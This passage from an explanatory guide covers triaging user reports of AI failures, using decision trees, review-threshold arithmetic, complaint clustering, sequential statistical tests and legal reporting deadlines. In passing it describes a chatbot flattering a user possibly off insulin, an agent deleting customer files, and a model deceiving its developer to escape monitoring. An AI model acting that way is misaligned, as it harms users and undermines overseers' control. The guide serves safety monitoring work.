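Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, make related complaints about CVSS, a severity score for security flaws. They say that the group behind the standard had not justified its formula, and that a high score did not predict which flaws attackers would commonly use. CVSS scores are accurate only to within half a point, so by their estimate a flaw scoring 8.9 is 60% "high" and 40% "critical". They also object that "decisions are not numbers", since staff who see a score of 8.9 must still work out what to do about the flaw.

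### Grids

A matrix assigns a priority to each combination of two factors. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) uses a small matrix to combine how much an organisation depends on a piece of software with how badly its failure would hurt the public.

| Role of the software | Minimal public harm | Material public harm | Irreversible public harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
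| Supports essential work | Medium | Medium | High |
| Essential | High | High | High |

Staff can learn a grid like this quickly, but five of the nine cells are "high", so it does little to separate the worst cases. Each cell also covers a wide range, so the grid can rate one fault above another that did more harm. Suppose a developer copied this pattern, with the number of people affected down the side (up to 10, up to 1,000, more) and the time each person lost along the top (up to a day, up to a week, more). A fault that lost 1,100 people an hour each, or 1,100 hours in total, would be "high". One that lost 900 people six days each, or 5,400 days in total, would be only "medium".

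A grid can also combine only two factors. Adding confidence, ongoing harm and reversibility would require several more grids and a rule for combining them.

### Decision trees and SSVC

In a decision tree, staff answer a few questions and look up the priority for that combination of answers. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for software flaws that Spring and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA's version has four outcomes. "Track" means no action for now, and "Track*" means closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

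An analyst first asks whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether only a public method exists, or neither. The other questions are whether attackers can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and which level the grid above gives. The four questions have 36 combinations of answers. These are the 12 for flaws that attackers are already using:

| Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Low | Medium | High |
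|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

All four combinations that lead to "Act" are in this table, so a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting never gets above "Attend". The question about how much control an attacker gains is the closest thing in the tree to a CVSS severity score, and it is only one of four.

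In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set their repair deadlines by a still simpler decision tree. Its four questions are whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, whether the affected machine can be reached from the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total control. *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, from CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, lists all 16 combinations of answers. Three or more "yes" answers mean a deadline of three days. If total control is the only "yes", the repair can wait for the next major upgrade.

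Trees also have faults. They grow quickly, since five questions with three answers each make 243 combinations. They leave ties, so fifty reports marked "Act" still need an order. People can also fill in the table wrongly. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*, which covers the decision to take on a report, says that the centre declines reports that aren't credible, but under its table the centre would accept some of them when several suppliers are involved, the flaw is extremely useful to attackers and public safety is at stake. Either policy could be defended. A reader can find the conflict by checking the rows, which would be harder with a formula.

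CISA's tree has no "unknown" answer, which is its most serious gap for AI reports. Analysts instead choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA says this requires reliable historical evidence, which AI developers rarely have. In Report C, the most reasonable assumption may well be that the user is fine, because most people who complain about an agreeable chatbot probably are.

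CISA's definitions of harm don't transfer well either. Physical harm to people counts as "irreversible" only when several deaths are likely, so one user's death would not qualify.

Spring and colleagues describe their trees as hypotheses that need empirical testing before anyone can consider them fit for use. The same is true of the tree below.

### Reports A, B and C in one tree

This tree uses the higher of a report's actual and potential severity. "Pool" means that staff keep the report for grouping and random audits but don't investigate it individually.

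| Severity | Further questions | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or critical | Has the harm happened, or could it still happen to this person? Yes or unknown | Now |
| Severe or critical | No, but others could easily meet the same failure, or nobody knows | Today |
| Severe or critical | No, and others are unlikely to meet it | This week |
| Moderate | Could quick action still limit or undo the harm to this person? Yes or unknown | Today |
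| Moderate | No, but others could easily meet the same failure, or nobody knows | This week |
| Moderate | No, and others are unlikely to meet it | Pool |
| Minor or negligible | None | Pool |
| Unknown | None | Ask the user today, then rate again |

The potential harm in Report A is severe. The pharmacist caught the mistake, so this user is safe, but anyone else who asks about the medicine could get the same answer. Staff should look at the report today.

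Report B has moderate potential harm. This customer's files have been restored from a backup, so examining the report quickly won't help them, but other customers' agents could delete files too. The report can wait until later in the week. If there were no backup, quick action might still recover the files, and the report would move up to today.

Report C is examined first because its potential harm is critical and nobody knows whether the user has stopped taking insulin. The first step is to contact the user, if the company has permission.

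Confidence has no row of its own because "unknown" answers already move a report up. Developers still need to check for fabricated reports, for example by comparing the pasted text with the stored conversation. A missing conversation doesn't prove that a report is fabricated, since the user may have deleted it.

Other developers could reasonably fill in the last column differently. CERT/CC treats those choices as a statement of how much risk a team will accept. If teams keep the questions the same, they can more easily see where they differ.

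### Ten dangerous reports in ten thousand

Suppose 10 of a week's 10,000 reports are dangerous. A label that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest sends 8 dangerous reports and about 200 harmless ones to review. Reviewers read 26 reports for every dangerous one they find, and 2 dangerous reports remain among the 9,792 unflagged ones.

The developer can catch more by lowering the threshold for a flag. The table shows how much review time that might take at two minutes per report. Only the first row comes from the example, and the other rates are guesses.

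| Dangerous reports caught | Others flagged | Reports to read | Hours a week | Extra hours per extra dangerous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 208 | 7 | |
| 90% | 5% | 509 | 17 | 10 |
| 95% | 15% | 1,508 | 50 | 67 |
| 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 333 | 566 |

Spending ten hours to find one more life-threatening failure seems well worth it, but 566 hours might do more good elsewhere. A developer should choose the threshold by comparing the value of finding one more such failure with what else could be done in the time it takes.

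Reading unflagged reports at random is a much less efficient way to find missed cases. Reading 5% of them means about 490 reports a week, or 16 hours, and would find about one missed case every ten weeks, or one per 163 hours of reading. Random reading is mainly useful for estimating how many cases the label misses.

Staffing also has to allow for busy weeks. Suppose a team can review 250 flagged reports a week and normally gets 208. If a news story doubles that number for one week, the team ends the week with 166 unread reports and needs about four more weeks to clear them. A team that could review only 208 a week would never clear its backlog, because new reports would take up all its capacity.

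Somebody also has to be on call on nights and weekends if reports in the "now" category are to be examined right away. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the hours in a week, so if reports arrive evenly, about six of the eight dangerous reports that the label catches will come in when the office is closed.

### Many mild reports, one serious fault

A tree that handles reports one at a time puts every mild complaint in the pool, even if five hundred people have made the same one. Dai and colleagues, who proposed a system of public reports about AI, contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Researchers have found troubling trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from the complaints as a whole. Officials who run the vaccine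 safety database instead look for side effects that people report unusually often. Dai and colleagues want particular patterns in reports to lead to action by the organisation that collects them.

Finding patterns starts with grouping similar reports. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, using doctors' comments on software that writes up patient visits. Doctors left 467 written comments across 50,123 visits. The researchers used a program to group comments with similar meanings, removed groups unrelated to safety, and grouped the remaining 390 comments again. The largest group had 72 comments about medication errors, such as misspelled names and wrong doses. A single misspelling might look minor, but this many comments about medication errors are a good reason to check how the software handles medicines.

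The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine and appears to come mainly from one specialist who commented often. The group's size doesn't show that the software is worse in that field. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 of the 470 doctors wrote none. Staff should therefore count the people in each group as well as the reports.

Grouping can also discard useful reports. On the first pass, the program treated 148 comments as noise and assigned them to no group, although some clearly described safety problems.

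Drug safety specialists look for patterns with disproportionality ratios, which compare how large a share of the reports about one drug mention a given reaction with the share for other drugs. A developer could compare model versions in the same way:

| | Wrong-dose complaints | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other versions | c = 60 | d = 8,940 | 9,000 |

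proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 0.67% = 4.5

reporting odds ratio = ad / bc = 4.6

Wrong doses make up 4.5 times as large a share of complaints about the new version, but the version doesn't necessarily make 4.5 times as many errors. If a broken button brought in 4,000 more complaints about the new version, wrong doses would fall to 0.6% of its complaints and the proportional reporting ratio would fall to 0.9. The signal would disappear even though the version gave wrong doses as often as before. Staff should therefore also compare complaints per conversation, though publicity can distort those too.

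### Checking after every report

Staff who repeat an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking. These tests ask whether a group of people makes up more than β times as large a share of the reports as of the users. One version keeps a running total of evidence, E, and updates it with each report:

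new E = old E + ln(1 + λ(x − βp))

Here p is the group's share of users, and x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each report counts. E starts at zero, and staff flag the group when E reaches ln(number of groups / α), where α is the accepted chance of ever flagging any group wrongly.

Suppose a new model version serves 10% of users, and staff are monitoring ten groups with β = 2 and α = 0.05. The threshold for E is ln(200), or about 5.3. The researchers adjust λ as reports arrive, but this example keeps it at 1. Each complaint about flattery from a user of the new version adds 0.59 to E, and each one from any other user subtracts 0.22. If 15 of the first 30 complaints come from the new version, E is about 5.5 and staff investigate. Even if all 30 complaints are as mild as "agrees with everything", the investigation could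 lead to the transcript in Report C.

The flag shows only that the group is over-represented in the reports. To conclude anything about harm, staff have to assume something about how readily people report. If the new version's users file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, their rate of harm is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

The researchers tried their tests on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. With β = 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The tests also find small groups more slowly than large ones that are equally over-represented.

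### When the law sets the deadline

Companies must report some events to a government by a deadline, whatever their place in the queue. The main AI reporting rules are in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table gives the deadlines as enacted, and later amendments may have changed them.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
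| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act applies from 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so providers of those systems need to confirm when their duties begin.

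The EU definition of a serious incident covers events that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues say this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They describe the two state laws as narrower, covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting for AI as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies to report illegal content to the government.

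None of these duties matches a severity level. If the user in Report C died, the harm would be critical on the sample scale and the EU duty might apply. But SB 53 probably wouldn't cover one death that followed bad advice, because its threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Yet SB 53 can cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt and a rater correctly calls the harm negligible.

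The form staff fill in therefore needs a separate question about legal duties and a record of when the company learned of the event. Lawyers could disagree about whether a company becomes aware when a report arrives or when somebody reads it, but a long queue is risky in either case.

### Measuring whether triage works

Time to first review should run from when the user sends the report to when somebody who knows the codebook opens it. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count. Suppose 20 severe reports arrive in a month. Staff open 17 after an hour and one after two days, and leave two unopened. The average wait for the opened reports is under four hours, which looks good only because it excludes the two unopened ones. The share opened within an hour, 17 of 20, is more informative.

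Staff should group these times by the final severity label. If they grouped them by the original label, a severe report mistakenly rated minor would be counted among the minor reports, where a wait would not cause concern.

For severe cases found late, staff should record how long the delay was and what revealed the case, such as an audit, a second complaint or a journalist. A low count of late cases can still mean that many were missed. In the 10,000-report example, the label misses about 104 dangerous reports a year, and reading a random 5% of unflagged reports would find about five of them. A manager should therefore multiply the number found in that sample by 20 to estimate the total missed.

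Staff should record whether each label changed because of new facts, a rating mistake or a revision to the codebook. If they raise a label after learning that the user went to hospital, the change isn't evidence of poor rating. They should also count increases and decreases separately. They will probably see more decreases, since they recheck nearly every severe report and few mild ones. If labels never change, most likely nobody is checking them.

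Any of these measures can mislead once managers use it as a target. If managers judge a team by time to first review, the team can open every report within an hour and close it without reading it. Having someone else re-rate a random sample of closed reports would reveal this.
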